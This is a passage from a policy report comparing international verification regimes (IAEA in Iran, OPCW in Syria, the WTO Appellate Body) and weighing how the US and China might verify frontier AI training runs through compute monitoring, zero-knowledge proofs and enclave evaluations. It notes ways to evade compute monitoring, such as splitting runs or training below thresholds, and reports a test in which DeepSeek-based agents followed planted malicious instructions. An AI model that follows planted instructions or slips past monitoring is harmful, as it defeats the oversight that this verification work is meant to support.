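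In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, Farrey (2026), speaking for Britain, France, Germany and the United States, replied that no technical or nuclear safety reason currently prevented inspectors from returning. The pattern of access weakens Iran's argument. Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr site on four dates in March and April 2026, yet it let inspectors in at the start of June while keeping them out of ten other facilities that were undamaged in the 2025 strikes. Danger may well explain why Iran won't open a bombed enrichment plant, but it doesn't explain very well why Iran admitted inspectors to Bushehr and not to the undamaged facilities.

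Iran's president has asked what guarantee there is that cooperation would prevent another attack. RUSI considers this a reasonable question. The same problem arose in the earlier model, where B had less reason to comply if it expected the same penalty whether or not it did. The IAEA cannot solve this problem by being more impartial, because it doesn't decide which countries are attacked.

### Where Iran and the IAEA stand at the end of 2026

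On 9 September 2026, the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council. The Board had delayed the report since June 2025 to give Iran more time, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) explains that the report does not itself impose new sanctions, and that Russia and China could veto any that followed.

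In November, Grossi proposed a gradual return of inspectors, but Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) found no sign that Iran had accepted a timetable. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's deputy foreign minister said that inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*). On 29 November, Eslami said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

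Nothing has replaced the IAEA's inspections of Iran's nuclear programme, which took more than 1,000 person-days a year before the war. The IAEA no longer knows where Iran's uranium enriched to 60% is. It estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of this uranium on 13 June 2025, possibly enough for ten bombs and a short technical step from weapons grade. Rauf calculates that it would fit into as few as 16 cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 cm across.

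The agency can still learn some things from satellite images. Grossi said in October that there was no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged facilities. Earlier in the year, the agency had seen regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but it could not tell what the vehicles were carrying. It also does not know the precise location of Iran's fourth enrichment plant. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the war began.

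Iran may not have diverted any uranium. But if it hasn't, it has given up the best way of showing this. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that Iran is cheating. It also thinks that a cheating Iran would keep inspectors out 90% of the time, and that an honest Iran afraid of being bombed would do so 60% of the time. Iran's refusal should then raise the government's estimate to 27%, while a clean report from a trusted inspector would have cut it to about 3%. (These percentages are illustrative, like those in the auditing example.)

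### Russia, Syria and the chemical weapons inspectors

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the treaty, then sent a fact-finding mission to investigate reports of further attacks. The mission could determine whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who had used them. In 2015 the Security Council, including Syria's ally Russia, voted unanimously to create a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to name those responsible.

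The new body blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for two mustard agent attacks. It was also investigating a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. On 24 October 2017, two days before its report was due, Russia vetoed an extension of the body's mandate, saying that the Council should read the report first. The report blamed Syria, and Russia called the investigation unprofessional and biased. Russia cast two more vetoes in November, which ended the body's work.

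Russia's criticisms of the method had some merit. The investigators did not visit Khan Shaykhun because they considered it too dangerous, and they took no samples at the air base from which the Syrian aircraft had allegedly flown. They relied partly on samples that other people had collected. But samples from the Syrian government, which is unlikely to have slanted evidence against itself, also contained sarin, and the chemistry matched Syria's former stockpile.

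The other members of the OPCW got round the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify the users of chemical weapons itself. Its Investigation and Identification Team blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including one in Douma in 2018 that killed 43 people. In 2024 the team also blamed Islamic State for an attack in 2015, so its findings were not all against one side.

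Russia argues that only the Security Council may assign blame, and rejects the findings of the OPCW's identification team as illegitimate. The best evidence for Russia's charge of bias came from inside the OPCW. Documents leaked in 2019 showed that an engineer there had disputed that the gas cylinders at Douma fell from the air. An OPCW inquiry concluded that he had not had access to all the evidence. The identification team later consulted outside experts and concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinders. The outside experts matter more than the inquiry, because an organisation's inquiry into its own critic is weak evidence of its fairness.

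Russia remained in the OPCW, and the investigations continued without its approval. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers for trying to hack into the OPCW's network, an accusation Russia denied. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Russia lost its seat on the executive council in 2023, probably more because of its invasion of Ukraine than because of Syria.

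Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW's inspectors in. In 2025 the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites connected to chemical weapons in Syria, far more than Assad had declared. That estimate supports the inspectors' long-standing doubts about Syria's declaration, but it does not prove who carried out any particular attack.

### The United States and the Appellate Body

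The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) decided appeals in trade disputes rather than carrying out inspections. When one WTO member accused another of breaking trade rules, a panel ruled on the dispute, and either side could appeal. Three of the Appellate Body's seven members heard each appeal, and their ruling was binding unless every WTO member, including the winner, agreed to reject it.

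The United States complained that the Appellate Body was making new rules instead of applying those that governments had agreed to. It objected that members treated their earlier rulings as precedents and gave opinions on questions they didn't need to decide. It also said they missed the 90-day deadline for deciding appeals and finished cases after their terms had ended. Many of its objections concerned rulings that restricted American duties on imports sold at unfairly low prices.

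The complaints about deadlines and expired terms were factually correct, and many other governments accepted that the system needed reform. Whether the Appellate Body had gone beyond the agreed rules is a matter of interpretation, so no later discovery could settle it the way the search of Iraq settled the question of stockpiles. The results show little sign of favouritism. President Trump's own economic advisers reported in 2018 that the United States had won about 86% of the cases it had brought, compared with a global average of 84%. But these win rates don't show whether the Appellate Body overreached, since a court that exceeds its powers may do so against everyone.

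Every WTO member had to consent to new appointments to the Appellate Body. The United States had refused to reappoint individual judges under President Obama, and from 2017 it blocked all appointments. When two judges' terms ended in December 2019, only one judge remained, and hearing an appeal required three. President Biden continued the policy.

Trade panels still issue public reports, and tariffs are much easier to observe than hidden uranium, so governments can usually see whether another member is breaking the rules. But a government that loses a case can now appeal to a body that no longer functions, which keeps the panel's ruling from ever becoming binding. The United States did this in January 2023 after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs. Eight months later, China did the same after a panel ruled for the United States against Chinese retaliatory tariffs.

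The European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and others set up a substitute in April 2020, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members agree in advance to take appeals to three arbitrators from a standing pool. The arbitrators should decide only what is needed to resolve the dispute and should normally finish within 90 days. These rules address two of the American complaints. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025. The United States has not joined, so the arrangement cannot settle appeals in cases involving the United States unless it separately agrees to arbitration.

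### What did each response cost?

| Response | Example | Cost to the accusing state | Cost to others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exit | Iraq ended cooperation in 1998 | Sanctions continued, and it could not show that it had disarmed | Almost four years without inspections for chemical or biological weapons |
| Partial withdrawal | Iran has kept most sites closed since the 2025 strikes | A report to the Security Council and no independent confirmation of its claims | They lost track of uranium close to weapons grade |
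| Refusal to accept findings | Russia rejects the OPCW's attributions | Repeated defeats in votes | Findings without Security Council penalties |
| Obstruction of appointments | The United States stopped filling seats on the Appellate Body | Opponents can block rulings in its favour | No guarantee of a final ruling against the United States |

Others lost the most information when a state withdrew fully or partly from inspections, because inspectors need the host's permission to enter its territory. UNMOVIC existed for almost three years before Iraq admitted it. But the OPCW's members agreed on a replacement within about seven months of the Russian vetoes, and trade negotiators agreed on one less than five months after the Appellate Body stopped working. Investigators could still study samples and witness accounts from Syria, and arbitrators could still read legal arguments, so the other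 governments needed only a forum where the state alleging bias had no veto.

Being right about bias did little to protect a state that accused inspectors. Of the three that did so, Iraq had the best evidence but suffered most, because governments that feared its weapons cared more about what it might be hiding than about who had intercepted its radio communications. Russia had much weaker evidence, but its Security Council veto protected both it and Syria from UN penalties. The United States suffered less than Iraq or Iran because its trade partners still wanted access to its market.

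Rejecting a finding did the least harm to everyone else, because the verifier could keep working and other governments could judge its evidence. An agreement between developers A and B would be more fragile. If B rejected a finding but let the auditor stay, A would still know what the auditor saw next, but if B locked the auditor out, A would have to decide whether to start its own training run with that refusal as its only new evidence.

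## Could the United States and China accept a common verifier for AI?

A government that did not believe a verifier could end an agreement on AI as easily as developer A could. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes what such an agreement between the United States and China might contain. Each country would declare in advance every training run that used more than a set amount of computing power on specified chips, and would let monitors follow the run. A large undeclared run would break the agreement.

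The two countries would promise only to warn each other. Neither would have to slow down, so this is a smaller commitment than the one between A and B, who had promised not to train large models at all. Such a deal makes sense if both countries expect the race to continue and neither thinks a small lead will last. A country that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to announce its plans to a rival. Daley assumes, without trying to prove it, that the two governments want warning badly enough to make a deal.

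### What the verifier would need to see

A declaration is only the inspected party's word, and the United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that self-reporting by developers does not remove the need for outside verification. A verifier would have to check how many chips a developer used and for how long. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, as in the American state laws, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days, and one of 10,000 chips in about 290.

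A verifier that knew only that a company had 100,000 chips would therefore know that the company could break the agreement within a month, but not whether it had. Electricity use would show that the chips were busy, but they might be answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, the verifier would need to know how the chips were connected and what they were doing. It would also need to know quickly, because a monthly report could arrive after the training run had finished. Daley points out that discovering a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

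All this evidence would reveal other things too. The table follows Daley's analysis, except for the point about export controls.

| Evidence | What it shows about compliance | What else it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip inventories | The largest run a country could carry out | How fast it could mobilise computing power; which chips China obtained despite American export controls |
| Electricity use | Whether a site is working at full load | Outages, and how reliable the country's computing is |
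| Network records | Whether many chips are working on one job | How a developer organises training, and where the bottlenecks are |
| Usage records | The size and length of each job | The timing of experiments, and which sites do military or intelligence work |

The inventories would be especially awkward for China. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A complete Chinese inventory would help American officials find the gaps in those restrictions, so Beijing could have good reason to refuse to provide one even if it intended to declare every run.

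Computing power is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. A country could split a training run among several companies or jurisdictions, or use a more efficient method to train a stronger model below the threshold. Reasoning models can also gain abilities without a new training run if they use more computation when answering. Daley still considers large runs a workable warning sign for now because they need so many chips and so much electricity in one place.

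### Who would hold the records?

Under Daley's plan, each country's law would require AI developers, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that expose later tampering. A technical secretariat, governed jointly by the two countries, would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with the chip inventories. If its staff found a discrepancy, they could ask to visit the site under "managed access", which lets the host shield unrelated secrets.

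Each country could instead leave the records with its own regulator. That would protect secrets better, but each government would then depend on a summary from the other's regulator. China's regulators already have some of the necessary powers. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that they can inspect training data and algorithms. But the rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China, so they might not cover a model trained for internal or military use. The rules also don't give outside evaluators a continuing role inside a developer.

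A joint secretariat would be an attractive target for spies because it would hold both countries' secrets. The IAEA believes that Iran obtained its confidential documents, and American and Chinese intelligence agencies are far more capable than Iran's. The secretariat could reduce the risk by reading detailed records on the developer's premises and taking away only its conclusions, much as Illinois lets developers restrict their auditors. But it would then have more trouble comparing records over time or rechecking an old finding.

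Monitoring equipment could also give hackers new ways into datacenters. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that researchers working on such equipment are trying to prevent this. China could cite UNSCOM as a precedent, since American intelligence bugged its camera system.

### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this conflict between transparency and security explains why arms control is so rare. A state will not rely on an agreement unless it can see enough to judge whether its adversary is complying. But the same access may expose weaknesses in the inspected state that the other side could exploit in a later crisis or war. As Daley explains, the conflict is worst when a state cannot check compliance from outside and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden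 work happen together.

Missile silos are relatively easy to verify because they are large, stay in one place and look like nothing else. Biological weapons are much harder, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon, and inspecting the factory may expose trade secrets. These problems are one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspectorate, though governments also disagreed over export controls and their own defensive research. AI falls somewhere in between. A large cluster is as visible as a silo, but its owner may use it for chatbots one week and intelligence analysis the next.

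Daley argues that better technology can make a deal harder to reach even when it lets a verifier learn more from less access, because the software that finds a hidden training run can also extract unrelated secrets from the same records. For example, on a scale of access from 0 to 100, Washington might need at least 40 to believe a clean report while Beijing would tolerate up to 50, so they could agree on any level in between. New software might then lower Washington's minimum to 30. If that software also extracted twice as many secrets from each unit of access, Beijing's limit would fall to 25, and no level would be acceptable to both. If it extracted only 50% more, Beijing's limit would be about 33 and a deal would still be possible.

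Better monitoring leaves less room for agreement only if it reduces the access the monitored country will tolerate faster than it reduces the access the verifier needs. Beijing would also have to consider what future AI systems might learn from the secretariat's stored records.

Daley thinks these fears could reinforce themselves. A country afraid of spying restricts what it hands over, which leaves its rival less sure that the country is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country cite this doubt to demand stronger proof. That requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the first country more afraid of spying.

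This has not happened with AI, because no such agreement exists, but the individual steps are familiar from nuclear arms control. Daley says the way to slow the process is to make monitoring "filterable", so that the monitored country can check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on instead of trusting inspectors to ignore what they were not meant to see. Cryptographic methods may make this possible for some records, though Daley regards it as unproven against a determined state. These methods also could not stop either country from combining the verifier's reports with its own intelligence.

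### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit a suspicious site, where they might also spy. The two countries disagreed on other points too, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

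Neither number came from seismology. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher, who argues in her history of nuclear verification that technical evidence narrows the range of sensible standards, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

A calculation shows how two governments could agree on all the technical facts and still want different numbers. Suppose each inspection has a 30% chance of exposing a country that is cheating, independently of the others. Three inspections would catch it 66% of the time and seven would catch it 92% of the time. With the 10% tolerance and 10% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, a government that begins with a 20% suspicion needs a hit rate of at least 60%. It would be satisfied with three inspections. A government that begins with a 50% suspicion needs a hit rate of at least 90%, and would have to insist on seven. (These figures are invented,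 and Khrushchev's offer presumably also reflected how much spying he was willing to risk.)

An agreement on training runs would raise similar questions. Negotiators would have to decide the size of the smallest hidden run the verifier must be able to detect, how soon it must detect it, and with what probability. They would also need a rule for counting a run that a country split among several sites.

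People who oppose the agreement for other reasons could exploit any uncertainty in the answers. Opponents of the nuclear test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but the opponents assumed the conditions that made it easiest. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen if the country were caught.

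Daley therefore wants experts from both countries to test monitoring systems before their governments take firm positions. The experts would agree on which cheating methods to test, disclose who funded the work and have other teams repeat it. An international group of scientists did similar work for what became the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but that work took two decades. Daley also concedes that the tests would not help if either government distrusted the panel that ran them.

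### Inspecting each other or sharing an inspectorate

Two countries with an arms control treaty have nearly always inspected each other. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, 95% of the mechanisms had the parties inspect each other and 4.9% used an institutional inspectorate. In treaties with more members, the institutional share was 47.4%. The institutional shares are consistent with 3 of 61 mechanisms in the two-state treaties and 18 of 38 in the others.

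The main explanation is that two countries can organise visits to each other, but a hundred countries can't easily organise thousands of visits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

The figures are weaker evidence than they look, because several of the two-state treaties belong to one series of American-Soviet agreements, so their mechanisms were hardly chosen independently. The figures also show only what governments chose, which may not be what worked best.

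The best-known example of parties inspecting each other began under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked the vehicles that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

Party-on-party inspection would remove A's original worry, because each government would rely on its own staff and have no reason to think the other had captured them. But it would make accusations less believable. If American inspectors reported a hidden Chinese run, Beijing could say they had invented it, so the two governments would face something close to the private monitoring problem. Inspectors would also work directly for the rival state, which would increase the fear of spying.

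An institutional inspectorate would give both governments the same report, but the report would be useful only if both believed it. If a joint team of American and Chinese inspectors examined the records instead, each government would hear from its own people and know what the other had seen. The inspectors could still disagree about ambiguous evidence, so the team would need a rule for reporting disagreements.

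Each country could also compare the verifier's findings with its own intelligence. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with a state's own monitoring, and all seven that forbid concealment, come from treaties between two states. Similar clauses would help because satellite images can reveal large data centres, though not what the chips are computing.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new international inspectorate for AI, but for a treaty with many members. It would monitor data centres continuously and inspect them when something looked wrong. Remote monitoring suits a limit on training runs, which would require continuous records, and institutional inspectorates have used it eight or nine times as often as inspectors sent by one treaty party to check another. Unusual computing activity would trigger some inspections automatically, because governments have been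 reluctant to demand an inspection of a country with a powerful ally. Under an agreement between the United States and China, the suspected country would itself be a great power. An automatic trigger would spare either government from making a formal accusation, but they would first have to agree on what counts as unusual.

A common verifier would be difficult to staff. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The verifier would probably lose staff to the companies it inspected, as AI evaluation organizations already do.

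China accepts some international inspection. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, notes that the IAEA works alongside two Chinese agencies to inspect China's civil nuclear sites. But as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which facilities to open. A verifier looking for undeclared AI training runs could not let the host country choose which sites to inspect.

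### Is verification possible without trust?

David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, thinks the effort is hopeless. He said on Fox News in September 2026 that China had already rejected a slowdown and that, unlike with the Soviet Union, "we don't have trust and we can't verify." The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned against handing "the whole ball game to China."

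The United States and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors outside each other's missile plants without trusting each other, so lack of trust is a weak objection to a U.S.-China pact on AI. Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact needs only to make cheating so easy to detect and so damaging to the cheater that compliance becomes the better choice. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She also doubts that evaluators embedded in companies would be enough, since they would not tell Washington whether Beijing was complying.

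Sacks has a stronger case when he says that the United States can't verify. Nobody has shown that a complete monitoring system would work against a state trying to defeat it. But he was responding to calls for a slowdown, in which the United States might lose its lead if a violation went undetected. An agreement to exchange warnings would do less harm if it failed, because neither country would have stopped training models.

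Chinese objections are more often about motive. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to state television, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). The account also said that substantive talks could start only after the United States had shown that safety rules bound its own companies equally. These complaints became stronger when Anthropic's Amodei called for a slowdown and for continued restrictions on chip sales to China in the same essay. Even a perfectly accurate verifier could serve containment if the limits it enforced mainly held China back.

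Some Chinese academics are more hopeful. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (also published by Tsinghua University), favours tamper-evident records and tests that third parties can repeat, so that nobody has to rely on a developer's claims.

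Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, which would mean inspection by competing companies rather than a third party. The reviewers would have expertise that a new inspectorate would lack and a strong motive to find faults. They would also have a motive to exaggerate those faults, so the company reviewed would have little reason to accept a bad result. To test a rival's model thoroughly, a company would need to send it many prompts and study the answers. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, works the same way, and American companies already accuse Chinese ones of doing it without permission. Reviewing finished models also would not reveal an undeclared training run.

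The most direct attempt to find common ground is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). Twelve Chinese and Western researchers published it on 24 November 2026 through the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises dialogues on AI risk. The paper examines how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims, and discusses three approaches that could complement each other: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

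Under an agreement on training runs, oversight would require people to examine records and visit sites, and both governments would have to trust those people. A proof-based method would let a country prove mathematically that a run stayed below the threshold. An infrastructure-based method would rely on chips and data centres that record their own activity, so suspicion would fall on whoever built them instead. Chinese officials have already voiced suspicions about Nvidia's chips.

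Shih and colleagues stress that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and that finding ones both countries will accept requires more research, testing and contact with public authorities. They also want both sides to trust the research itself, which resembles Daley's case for joint testing. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) had already suggested verification as a suitable subject for joint work, though the two papers share some authors. The paper by Shih and colleagues shows that researchers from both countries can agree on a list of options, but it does not commit either government to any of them.

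### How each government treats the other's findings

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. His department runs the centre, promotes American industry and enforces export controls against Chinese companies, so from China's point of view the centre had a conflict of interest. The tests may still have been sound, and Chinese researchers could try to reproduce the results because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models.

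China's best-documented response is to an accusation rather than a test. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China has also accused the United States of trying to build an AI monopoly.

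China makes similar charges. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of security flaws that would allow American surveillance. Meanwhile, the US State Department told its embassies to publicise the dangers of Chinese models.

These disputes are only a rough guide to how either country would treat a common verifier. Neither government helped set the tests or choose the agency that accused it, so each could reject the findings without giving anything up. A government would find it more awkward to reject a report from a verifier it had helped appoint, though Russia did so over Syria.

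### What have the two governments agreed?

As of early December 2026, neither government has announced an agreement to declare training runs, admit inspectors or appoint a common verifier. They have agreed to talk and to tell each other about serious incidents.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to open an official dialogue on AI, two years after the last one, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September as part of trade consultations. After a summit in Washington later that month, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected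 the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, so a verifier would have no agreed text to check against.

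The incident channel is also vague. As late as 17 November, public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the channel would not require strategic trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. But it would still depend on both sides answering. During the 2023 spy balloon dispute, the American defence secretary used an existing hotline and the Chinese military did not connect the call.

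That example comes from Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China to rate the chance of progress on twelve possible topics for the AI dialogue. They gave only two a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. Six people involved in unofficial talks were more optimistic about nearly every topic. The sample is tiny and comes largely from Kimmel's own contacts. Kimmel also thinks that China may see proposals to declare computing power as a covert way to contain the country.

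A quarrel over tariffs might interrupt the AI talks if they are held within trade consultations. China suspended several dialogues on unrelated subjects after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

The incident channel could still help prepare for an agreement to declare training runs. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which incidents to pass on. They would probably also need technical staff to handle them. An agreement to declare training runs would need much the same arrangements, but for far more sensitive records.

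## Can technical proof take the place of trust in a verifier?

Developer A would have needed to trust the auditor much less if B could have sent evidence that A could check on its own computers. Researchers are developing three ways to produce such evidence without exposing B's secrets. B could supply a mathematical proof, the two companies could run a test inside a sealed part of a processor, or they could share a data centre that repeats samples of the work B has declared.

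All three methods use commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters computed from a file, such as a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves). Nobody can work out the file from the string, and any change to the file produces a different string. Once B has published a commitment to its weights, it can't pass off another model as the one it committed to.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

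A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement might be that the model behind a certain commitment gave a certain answer to a certain prompt. B would prove it in four steps:

1. B publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. It runs the model on A's prompt and commits to the intermediate results.
3. It expresses the rules of the calculation as equations between polynomials.
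4. It evaluates the polynomials at random points, disguises the values so that they reveal nothing about the weights, and sends them to A. It must derive the points from its own commitments, so it can't choose convenient ones.

A can then check the proof without ever seeing the weights. A few random points are enough because two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so a false calculation fails almost everywhere. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, draws points from a set of about 2¹²⁴ and calculates that a false claim would survive any given round of checks with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰³. (Sable omits the disguise in step 4, so it suits only models whose weights are already public.)

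The best-known system is FlashProve, which Anthropic and several partners released in November 2026. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one commitment to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes another system, which saves work by proving only a random sample of the calculation.

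| System | Model | Time to produce a proof | Time to check it | Hides the weights? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens on one GPU | 17 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU | 19 seconds | No |
| Seal, Then Sample | Llama 2, 70 billion | 13.9 hours for one run of the model | 46 seconds | No |

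Progress has been fast. An earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). But FlashProve still uses 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needs to process the same text, and it handles only 1,024 tokens at a time. A developer could use it for an audit, but hardly for every customer.

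These systems also prove something slightly different from what developers run. Ordinary AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Proof systems need exact arithmetic, so they usually prove a stand-in for the model that uses whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that when researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with FlashProve's stand-in, none matched the stand-in's preferred token at every position. To prove exactly what customers received, a developer would have to serve them the stand-in, which might be somewhat less accurate.

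A developer can also prove an audit result. Using the method in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, it can show that a model with fixed, private weights achieved a stated score on public inputs. At FlashProve's speed, proving 1,000 questions and answers of 1,024 tokens each would take one GPU about 2.6 hours, and checking the proofs on one computer would take almost five hours. However, developers can train a model on public questions, so a genuine score may be weak evidence that the model is safe.

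An agreement to limit training runs would require proofs about training, which are much less mature. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates costs for models of up to 13 billion parameters by adding up tests of separate operations rather than proving a complete training run. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, think a proof of concept at frontier scale could be ready in about 36 months. They would prove only randomly chosen steps of the run, and check the chips' actual rounded arithmetic. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, whereas an earlier estimate put proving everything at about 500,000 times that cost. Nobody has built the system, and they list thirteen unsolved problems. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, both of which matter for current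 models.

### Tests inside a sealed processor

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can keep the test questions secret as well as the weights. The processor encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the owner of the machine cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the first use of an enclave to test one organisation's proprietary model on another's private questions. The procedure is as follows:

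1. One party rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. This gives it no special power except to switch the enclave off.
2. The processor signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, using a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip. Each party checks that the fingerprint matches the software it expected.
3. The developer sends in its weights and the evaluator sends in its questions, both over encrypted connections.
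4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out sensitive parts if the enclave confirms that those parts use only approved functions, which cannot send data out.
5. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs it and releases only the results they agreed on.

The signed fingerprint is evidence that the approved software processed those weights and questions. In the pilot, AVERI, Miles Brundage's institute, evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private questions.

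Enclaves require far less computation than proofs. Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5%, and say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. A year earlier, *Attestable Audits* (2025) had run safety tests in enclaves on ordinary processors, which was 100 times slower than using a GPU and cost 21.7 times as much.

The pilot did not meet the full standard. Rewriting Gemini to use only open components would have been too much work, so AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the report on what software was running. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. Here the cloud provider was also the company being examined, and half of the paper's authors work there. AVERI may have had good reason to trust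 Google, but a rival would probably want the enclave to run elsewhere.

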